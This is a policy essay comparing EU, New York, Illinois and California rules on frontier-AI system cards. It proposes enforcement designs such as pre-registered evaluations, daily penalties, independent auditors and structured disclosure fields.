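The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes systemic risk if a model's training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the European Commission can also designate smaller models. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the EU threshold, or of learning that it will. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets. This solves the problem that remains with New York's register, because anyone can compare the listed models with the published system cards.

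Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act states these duties in a few lines, and a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives the detail. Companies can follow the Code to show that they comply. A company that does not sign must satisfy the Commission another way. The first signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

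Under that chapter, a company sends a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must cover:

| Subject | Required information |
|---|---|
| The model | Its abilities, how the company developed it, how people will use it and how it is meant to behave |
| The decision to release it | Why the remaining risk is acceptable, with what safety margin, and what would make that argument fail |
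| Tests | Methods, results, how testers drew out the model's abilities, and random samples of its inputs and outputs |
| Safeguards | The protections in place and their limits |
| Outside evaluators | Their reports, or the reasons for not using any |

The Code therefore calls for close equivalents of the three main items that Reed and colleagues found missing from system cards, but in a document for the regulator. Giving these details to the regulator instead of publishing them answers the objection that they could help attackers or competitors, but it also means that most people who could spot a mistake never see the document.

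The report is due by the time the company puts the model on the European market, though a company acting in good faith can send an interim version and take up to 15 more working days to finish the full one. The company must keep the report up to date, and revise it at least every six months for its most capable models. A system card, by contrast, usually describes a model as it was at release.

The Code asks companies to publish at most a summary of the model report, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove sensitive details. A company that relies on its model report to satisfy SB 53, as OpenAI does, therefore has to publish more in California than the Code asks.

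CSIS finds that European law covers more models and more kinds of danger than any American state's law. Its incident rules are also broader. Companies that follow the Code have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The breach at Hugging Face would fit the cybersecurity category far more easily than it fits California's definition, because that category requires neither a death nor a billion dollars in damage. This assumes the reporting duty applies to a model still in testing.

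CSIS notes that the AI Act itself does not require third-party evaluations. The Code does ask for them, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when the company has searched for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. The company chooses the evaluator, as it will in Illinois.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can order a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

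Four months is too short to judge how the Commission will use these powers. Before it fines a company, it must send the company its preliminary findings and let it reply, so even a case opened on the first day could easily run into 2027. Companies also have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

### How the three designs compare

| | New York | Illinois | European Union |
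|---|---|---|---|
| Public list of those covered | Large developers that have registered | Large developers that have registered | Models with systemic risk |
| Outside check | None required | Yearly audit by a firm the developer chooses | The Commission can test the model; the Code also asks for outside evaluators |
| What the public sees | Framework and transparency report | The same, plus a summary and redacted copy of the audit | Summaries, where necessary |
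| What only officials see | Incident reports and summaries of in-house risk | The same | The full model report and incident reports |
| Maximum fine | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European Union has by far the strongest powers, but their effect depends on whether the AI Office uses them. Its officials could find a flaw in a model report without outsiders ever hearing about it. The FDA could also impose large fines for missing trial results, and outsiders could tell that it wasn't doing so because the trial register was public. If the AI Office were equally inactive, the public would have much less evidence of it.

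Of the three, only Illinois gives readers a yearly report on each large developer written by an outside auditor. The report may be bland, but an auditor who signs it by name risks embarrassment if a scandal later shows that it was wrong, and that risk could partly offset the pressure to please the client. New York's contribution is more basic. It will have a permanent office with its own income and the power to request more information.

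These designs would work better together. The EU's list of models could show which system cards are missing in the United States, and an Illinois auditor could compare a developer's American card with the report it sent to the EU. No law requires that comparison, but the auditor has a right to see all reasonably necessary material, which might include the EU report.

### Federal attempts to override state law

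The federal government could still override the New York and Illinois laws through pre-emption. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a budget bill but dropped it before the bill passed.

President Trump's executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the law is invalid. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress adopt a light national framework that would override existing and future state AI laws.

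The White House softened its position slightly after Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April because the model was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. According to CSIS, officials considered requiring a government review before release. The June order instead created a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government early access. In September, a White House official still told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would harm American innovation.

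The three state laws share most of their definitions, and a single system card can satisfy much of all three, so the complaint about a patchwork is weaker for frontier models than for AI in general. The differences do add some work, such as two registrations and separate incident reports. CSIS argues that Congress should treat the states as test beds and build a national law from what works. A federal law with registration, audits and full reports to a regulator could be better than any of the state laws, but one that overrode them and required only a published framework would end the Illinois audits, possibly before the first one took place.

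Both states have prepared for a federal law that leaves theirs in force. New York lets DIGIT accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal rule. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that Illinois goes further and would accept compliance with federal rules in place of its own, but only if they require independent audits at least as strict as the state's. By mid-November neither the task force nor Congress had stopped New York's preparations, and large developers had until 1 January 2027 to register there.

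## Enforcement and format designs for system cards

On 7 December 2026, before SB 53 was a year old, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, a bill to expand it. She had said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. AB 1 would put outside safety auditors inside major AI companies and extend the law to more companies and to the development of models (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). It would also lower the computing threshold to 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the figure the EU uses, and the state's attorney general is co-sponsoring it (Mowshowitz, 2026, *RTFB*).

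*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report that Scott Singer led for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Lawmakers may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, but may leave the public exposed if they wait. The law therefore trusts companies to design their own safety practices and publish the evidence, while the government checks their claims. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides "no systematic way to verify compliance", so enforcement depends on press reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI is right about the law as it stands. The attorney general can subpoena a company he suspects, but nobody routinely checks system cards.

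Seven designs could provide those checks. Nobody has measured how any of them affects system cards, so the evidence comes from other fields.

| Design | Main shortfall it targets | Closest existing example |
|---|---|---|
| Public list of covered models and updates | Non-filing | The EU's list of models with systemic risk |
| Evaluations registered before results are known | Selective reporting | Clinical trial registers |
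| Automatic notices and daily penalties | Lateness and non-filing | New York's $1,000 a day for failing to register |
| Statement signed by an executive | Inaccuracy | Certification of company accounts |
| Auditors assigned and paid independently | Inaccuracy | Gujarat's pollution audits |
| Regulator spot checks | Inaccuracy | The European Commission's power to test models |
| Protected reporting by staff | Selective reporting | SB 53's whistleblower rules |

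### Listing the models and registering the tests

New York and Illinois will list companies, but a developer must publish a card for each model. A list of models would assign each covered model a number and show its release date and a link to its card. If a developer published no card, anyone could see that the link was missing.

The list could have one line for each update, with a new card due only when the developer has changed the model substantially or repeated its safety tests. This would address the likely objection from developers that they adjust their models constantly and cannot write a card for every adjustment. The list would need to show only that a model exceeded the computing power threshold, not how much it used. It would still omit any model whose developer wrongly believed it was below the threshold, so the regulator would need the power to ask developers how much computing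 power they used.

A test missing from a system card is harder to notice than a missing card. Developers could make such omissions visible by registering their planned evaluations before running them, as drug trial sponsors do. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collect AI test results in a common format. They hope to link these records to PREP-Eval, a proposed protocol for registering AI tests in advance. Their format already has a field for the address of a registered plan, but it was filled in for 0.0% of benchmarks.

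Some plans would be too sensitive to publish. A developer could instead publish a hash, a short code calculated from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. Suppose a developer publishes the hash of its test plan on 1 March and shows the plan to the regulator in June. The regulator recalculates the hash, and if the two match, the developer did not rewrite the plan after seeing the results. The register must also show how many plans each developer has deposited, because a developer could otherwise deposit ten and show the regulator only the one that suited its results.

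A good scientific objection to registration is that testers often make their most important discoveries by following up odd model behavior, which no plan can foresee. Registration should therefore apply only to the main tests before release, and developers should publish the rest under the label "exploratory". A harder problem is that a company could run a test privately and register it only after seeing a result it likes. Nobody could detect this from the register, but the company's computer logs might show it or its staff might report it.

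### A one-off cap against a daily penalty

SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Suppose a developer releases a model without the required report and that:

- each day without the report saves the developer $20,000, because customers have not yet seen a bad test result;
- there is a 50% chance that the state detects the breach and imposes the full penalty;
- a court treats the missing report as one violation, however long it lasts.

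The table compares the cap with a penalty of $50,000 for each day the report is late.

| Days late | Saved by silence (*S*) | Expected cost, one-off $1 million | Expected cost, $50,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $200,000 | $500,000 | $250,000 |
| 30 | $600,000 | $500,000 | $750,000 |
| 90 | $1.8 million | $500,000 | $2.25 million |
| 365 | $7.3 million | $500,000 | $9.1 million |

Under the cap, withholding disclosure becomes profitable after 25 days. A developer that is already late has no financial reason to hurry, since another day adds nothing to the penalty. Under the daily penalty, each extra day costs the developer an expected $25,000 and saves it $20,000.

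A daily penalty can still be too small. At New York's rate for failing to register, the expected cost in this example would be $500 a day. The probability of punishment matters as much as the rate. If the state punished only one breach in twenty, it would have to charge more than $400,000 a day to make nondisclosure unprofitable.

Automatic notices are meant to raise that probability. On the day a report is due, software would check the list of models for a link to the report and send the developer a notice if it is missing. No official would have to decide to open a case, the step at which the FDA's enforcement mostly stopped. The penalty should run from the due date, not from the end of a grace period. With a 30-day grace period, the developer in the example could save $600,000 by reporting late, without risking a penalty.

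The penalty should probably also rise with revenue. A $50,000 penalty is nearly 4% of a day's revenue for a company at SB 53's $500 million threshold, but only 0.04% for a developer with $50 billion a year.

A developer facing a daily charge may rush out a thin report. A state could accept an interim version first, as the EU's Code of Practice does, if that version listed what was missing.

None of this deters a developer that files on time but leaves out a bad result. If the chance of detection and punishment is 1%, the daily penalty would have to exceed $2 million to outweigh a saving of $20,000. Legislatures are unlikely to set penalties that high, so someone has to inspect the company.

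### Signatures, auditors, spot checks and staff

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a senior executive to sign a yearly statement of compliance. For a system card, the executive could sign a short statement: "This card includes every evaluation registered for this model, and I know of no result that would change its conclusions."

Requiring an executive's signature is a weak safeguard, but it adds almost no burden. Executives may sign whatever their lawyers give them. Most of the companies in Rice and Weber's study had reported that their weak financial controls were effective, even though the rules already required personal certification. Still, a signature makes it harder for executives to claim ignorance later, and a nervous executive may ask the head of each testing team to sign too.

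California has gone further in preparing for outside auditors. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, while SB 813 creates a framework for "independent verification organizations". The California Assembly's analysis of SB 813 calls these "effectively super-auditors" because they would judge whether a developer goes beyond the legal minimum. An early version of AB 1405 also let people report misconduct by auditors (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)*, 2025). Governor Newsom has signed both bills and ordered agencies to speed up their work on them. In November his administration recommended mandatory independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

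A registry would give the state a pool of vetted firms, from which it could assign auditors independently of developers. The state could pay them from a levy on developers, like the one that funds New York's office. The Gujarat experiment suggests this would lead auditors to report more honestly, at least where someone can repeat their measurements.

A lottery could assign an auditor who lacks the relevant expertise, such as a computer security specialist judging a test about biological viruses, and only a handful of firms may be qualified in either field. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) notes that lawmakers "are still learning about the pitfalls" of such audits. The state could run a separate draw for each subject and keep an auditor in place for two or three years. If only two firms are qualified, choosing between them at random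 is only slightly better than letting the developer choose.

AB 1's embedded evaluators would have an advantage over a yearly auditor because they would work on site and may see tests that never appear in the system card. They may also grow friendly with the people they check, so they would need to rotate.

Regulators could check the auditors, or the developers directly, by repeating a random sample of tests. Suppose a card reports 20 evaluations and three of the results are false. If the regulator repeats two at random, the chance of picking at least one false result is

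1 − (17/20 × 16/19) ≈ 0.28.

If the regulator repeats five tests, the chance is 60%. An honest result can also change when someone repeats the test, because models do not always give the same answer. The regulator would need the original settings, and should investigate only differences too large to be luck.

A regulator cannot find unpublished tests by repeating the published ones. Similarly, Shen and colleagues argue that an outsider with access to a model has some ways to check that a company used the training data it disclosed, but will find it very hard to show that the company disclosed all the data it used. The regulator should therefore also sample the developer's computer logs. If the logs record 26 evaluations and the card reports 20, the regulator can ask the developer to explain the other six.

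Staff may know about a missing test without searching any logs. SB 53 protects some of them, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened the safeguards. Restoring protection for contractors would be a sensible start, since they can see a bad result as easily as employees. In their report for the governor, Bommasani and colleagues also recommended safe harbours for outside evaluators, so that researchers could test a model without fear of legal action from its developer.

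Companies worry that employees will leak secrets or raise false alarms, and some will. That is a reason to protect reports to a regulator before protecting reports to a newspaper, because an official can look at the evidence and drop the matter without anyone publishing a trade secret.

### Fixed fields beside free text

Auditors and regulators can work faster if every card presents the same facts in the same way. Social media companies each designed their own reports, which made them hard to compare.

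Google published an early "transparency report" in 2010, with figures on governments' requests to remove content or hand over information. According to *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024), 88 technology companies had published such reports by 2021. The reports gathered useful information in one place, but each company chose what to count and how, so readers could rarely compare them.

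The EU's Digital Services Act required the largest platforms to report specific figures, including the number of content moderators for each language. X, formerly Twitter, reported over 2,000 moderators whose primary language was English and at most two each for Italian, Dutch, Polish and several others. A company free to choose what to report about its moderation team would have had no reason to include these numbers.

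The 2024 paper draws six principles from this history. A report should be in one place, follow a fixed structure and give enough context for readers to understand it. Someone other than the company should choose its contents, every company should use the same form, and each should explain its methods. Social media reports often met the first three principles but generally did not meet the other three.

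A system card could have perhaps 15 fixed fields for each evaluation, with a box for free text beside them. The fields would hold facts such as the number of questions and the model version. The developer could use the box to explain why the test matters or why an odd score is misleading. STREAM's 28 criteria would be a good source of fields for chemical and biological tests.

Four further rules would make the fields more useful.

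A developer that did not run a core test should have to write "not tested" and give a reason, such as cost, lack of time or no suitable test. A blank could mean that nobody ran the test, that the developer withheld the result or that someone forgot to fill it in. A developer that had run the test would be lying if it wrote "not tested." Developers may give "no suitable test" as a reason too readily, but readers could count how often each one does so and ask why its competitors found a test.

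**Coded redactions.** SB 53 requires developers to describe the kind of information they removed and to keep the full text themselves. A short code could give the legal ground for each removal, such as trade secrets or public safety, and a regulator could hold the complete version. SB 1047 contained part of this idea, since it would have required developers to keep an unredacted audit report and show it to the attorney general on request, according to LegiPlex. A government archive of AI companies' secrets would attract thieves. If that risk seemed too high, the developer could keep the text on its premises for officials to read, and a published hash would let them check that nobody had altered it.

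Each correction to a system card should show the old value, the new one, the date and the reason. A developer may fear that a long list of corrections will make it look more careless than a rival that never corrects anything. Regulators could reduce that fear by promising not to penalise mistakes that a developer promptly corrects on its own initiative.

**Machine-readable files.** Illinois already requires these for safety summaries. Combined with fixed fields, they would let a program compare hundreds of evaluations in seconds.

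### A sample record

Two invented developers, Northgate and Calder, each test a model's knowledge of biological weapons. In prose, Northgate's card gives a score of 62% and Calder's gives 60%, and both companies conclude that the risk is low. Their structured records might look like this:

| Field | Northgate | Calder |
|---|---|---|
| Model version tested | The released version | A version from five weeks before release |
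| Plan registered before testing | Yes, 2 March 2027 | No |
| Questions | 200 | 40 |
| Answer format | Choose every correct option out of four | Choose one option out of four |
| Safeguards during the test | Off | On |
| Refusals, marked as wrong | 0 | 8 |
| Score | 62% | 60% |
| 95% margin of error | ±7 points | ±15 points |
| Runs completed | 2 | 4 |
| Runs reported | 2 | 1 |
| Human experts' score | 55% | Not tested: cost |
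| Score that would cause concern, set in advance | 70% | None |
| Redactions | Prompts: public safety | Prompts: trade secret |
| Changes since publication | 14 May 2027: score corrected from 65% | None |
| Developer's comment | "Beat our experts but often failed at planning several steps ahead" | "Provides no meaningful help to attackers" |

The two scores no longer look alike. Calder's model got 24 questions right and refused eight. It answered 75% of the 32 it attempted correctly, which would have been above Northgate's level of concern, so its safeguards make its score too low as a measure of ability. But Calder also used the easier answer format, which makes the score too high because a random guess is much more likely to be right. The record makes it clear that a reader cannot tell which model knows more about biological weapons.

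Calder's three missing runs are more worrying. Calder may have left them out for an innocent reason, such as a wrong setting, or because they produced higher scores. A regulator could use a program to find every record in which a developer completed more runs than it reported, and start its enquiries with those.

Northgate's result also looks less reassuring in the record than in its prose. Its model beat the experts, and with a margin of error of seven points, its true rate could be as high as 69%, just below the level the company had set. A reader might want to see the next model's result before feeling reassured.

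All of this depends on what the developers enter. If Calder had entered "1" as the number of runs it completed, nothing in its record would have looked wrong.

### Evaluation Cards

Reuel and colleagues have built a working system of this kind. It collects published results, benchmark descriptions and facts about models from existing databases and combines them into a record for each result. It does not rely on developers filling in forms, because people have rarely used such forms.

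Each record traces a score to its source. "GPT-5 scored 99% on MATH", for example, could refer to several versions of a mathematics test. The system identifies the family of tests, any larger collection the result came from, the particular benchmark, the subset of questions and the scoring rule. It then draws attention to four things:

- whether the published settings are enough to repeat the test;
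- how much of the benchmark's documentation is complete;
- whether the developer or someone else reported the score;
- whether different sources disagree.

Specialists can see the names of the missing settings, while other readers get a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

In June 2026 the collection held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the model-benchmark pairs lacked at least one basic setting, usually the maximum answer length or the "temperature", which controls how random the answers are. For 180 pairs that both developers and outsiders had reported, outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, while developers' records contained none.

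For 98.2% of model-test pairs, only one party had reported a score, so readers seldom have a second result to compare. When they do, it can be very different. GPT-5's published scores on one set of mathematics problems range from 84.7% to 98.9%. The two scores for Llama 3.2 on a general knowledge test are 20.9% and 61.8%, although the two organisations may have tested different sizes of the model.

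Gaps in the collection affect some of these figures. The typical benchmark had only 10.7% of its documentation fields filled in, but the database of benchmark descriptions covers just 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with a description were 93% complete and the rest 11%, so the 10.7% largely reflects how many benchmarks the database covers so far. Software also infers when two names refer to the same benchmark, and it was right for 77% of a sample of benchmarks.

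Reuel and colleagues warn of what they call "safetywashing", in which a developer presents complete documentation as evidence of good testing. Suppose one company gives its model ten easy biology questions and fills in every field, so its record is 100% complete. A second company spends months on a demanding test but withholds its prompts, so its record is 90% complete. A ranking by completeness would put the useless test first. To discourage this misreading, the system gives no grades or pass marks, though the researchers admit they cannot fully prevent it.

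Once the law makes system card fields compulsory, regulators will find it hard not to count the completed ones, and companies will quote the total in their publicity.

### The case against standardised disclosure

Fixed fields in a system card go out of date. For example, OpenAI's reasoning models have generally not let users set temperature, so a blank temperature field may not be an omission. A legislature that wrote the field into a statute could take years to remove it. An agency should therefore maintain the list of fields and review it every year, and most fields should cover how a developer tested its model without prescribing particular tests. Ziosi and colleagues treat the level of detail in a developer's safety framework as one of the early choices that will shape California's approach for years, and the same is true of the choice of fields in a card.

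Firms can also learn to tailor their disclosures to the form. If the form covers biological weapons and cyberattacks, a developer may neglect a danger it omits. Teams may choose tests that are easy to document over tests that are hard to pass. Free text and the "exploratory" label let honest developers report unexpected findings, but they do little about dishonest developers. Detecting dishonesty requires spot checks and outside experts, so a better form is a poor substitute for enforcement.

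The risk of misuse is easier to manage. A developer can record that a test had 200 questions without publishing any of them, and can give prompts that could help an attacker only to a regulator. But detailed scores may still show criminals which model is best at a dangerous task. For the most sensitive tests, perhaps the public should get only a score range or a statement that the model exceeded a threshold.

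Cost is a bigger concern for small companies than for large ones. Suppose a card covers 50 evaluations and each record takes four hours of staff time at $150 an hour. The records would cost $30,000, not counting the tests themselves. That is 0.006% of revenue for a company at SB 53's $500 million threshold, but 1.5% for a start-up with revenue of $2 million. Exempting small companies has a drawback, however, because their models may one day pose catastrophic risks, according to SB 53's findings, which AGORA reproduces. A compromise would be to ask small developers only for fields that testing software can fill in automatically. A shared form could also save money for companies that now report separately to several governments, according to the 2024 paper on transparency reports.

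American free-speech law may be the hardest obstacle, because the First Amendment limits what a government can make a company say. The Supreme Court has applied different standards to different kinds of disclosure, but according to the same 2024 paper, the government must always show that a requirement is properly tailored to an important enough goal. Courts have been more tolerant of rules that require plain facts in advertising than of rules that require opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation.

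That ruling suggests that the wording of a field affects whether it would survive a court challenge. A developer would have a better chance of defeating a field that requires a judgement on a disputed subject, such as "Is this model safe for the public?", than one that requires a fact, such as "Number of questions". Required reasons for not running a test fall somewhere between the two. A form limited to facts would be legally safer, but it would leave out the developer's interpretation, which readers also need. The state could invite that interpretation in the free-text box and rely on the ban on misleading statements to keep developers honest.

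The most far-reaching objection is that better disclosure may change very little. Shen and colleagues cite a study of 18 disclosure policies that found they were often ineffective or counterproductive, because the information was poor or companies found loopholes. They also cite the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, who argue that most people neither understand nor use the mass of information that disclosure laws produce. Similarly, few people choosing a chatbot will read the margins of error in a system card.

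Regulators, researchers and companies deciding which model to build into their products would also read the table. *Trust but Verify* also treats evidence for future laws as a main purpose of SB 53, which does not require the public to read anything. But officials can ignore good evidence as easily as customers can. A disclosure is more likely to matter if it automatically triggers a consequence, such as an outside test before release when a score exceeds a set level. Under SB 53, a developer could complete every field perfectly, report that its model had crossed the developer's own danger threshold, and release the model the same day if its framework allowed it. The Newsom administration's recommendations move toward automatic consequences by proposing that the state set baseline standards for all AI developers.
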